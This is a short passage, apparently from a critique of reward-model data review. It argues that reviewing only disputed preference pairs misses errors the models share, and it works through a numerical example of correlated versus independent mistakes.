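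Reviewing disputed pairs also misses every mistake the models share. Liu and colleagues regard agreement between the policy and the reward model as low-risk because they assume the policy is already strong. That assumption fails if both models have learned that good safety advice means gloves, boots and a first-aid kit.

High agreement can mean that more errors go undetected. Suppose two reward models each rank 20% of pairs wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs and are both wrong on 4%. If they share most of their mistakes, they might disagree on only 10% and both be wrong on 15%. Reviewing every disputed pair would take less work in the second case but leave nearly four times as many errors. A developer can estimate the shared errors only by having specialists check a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree.
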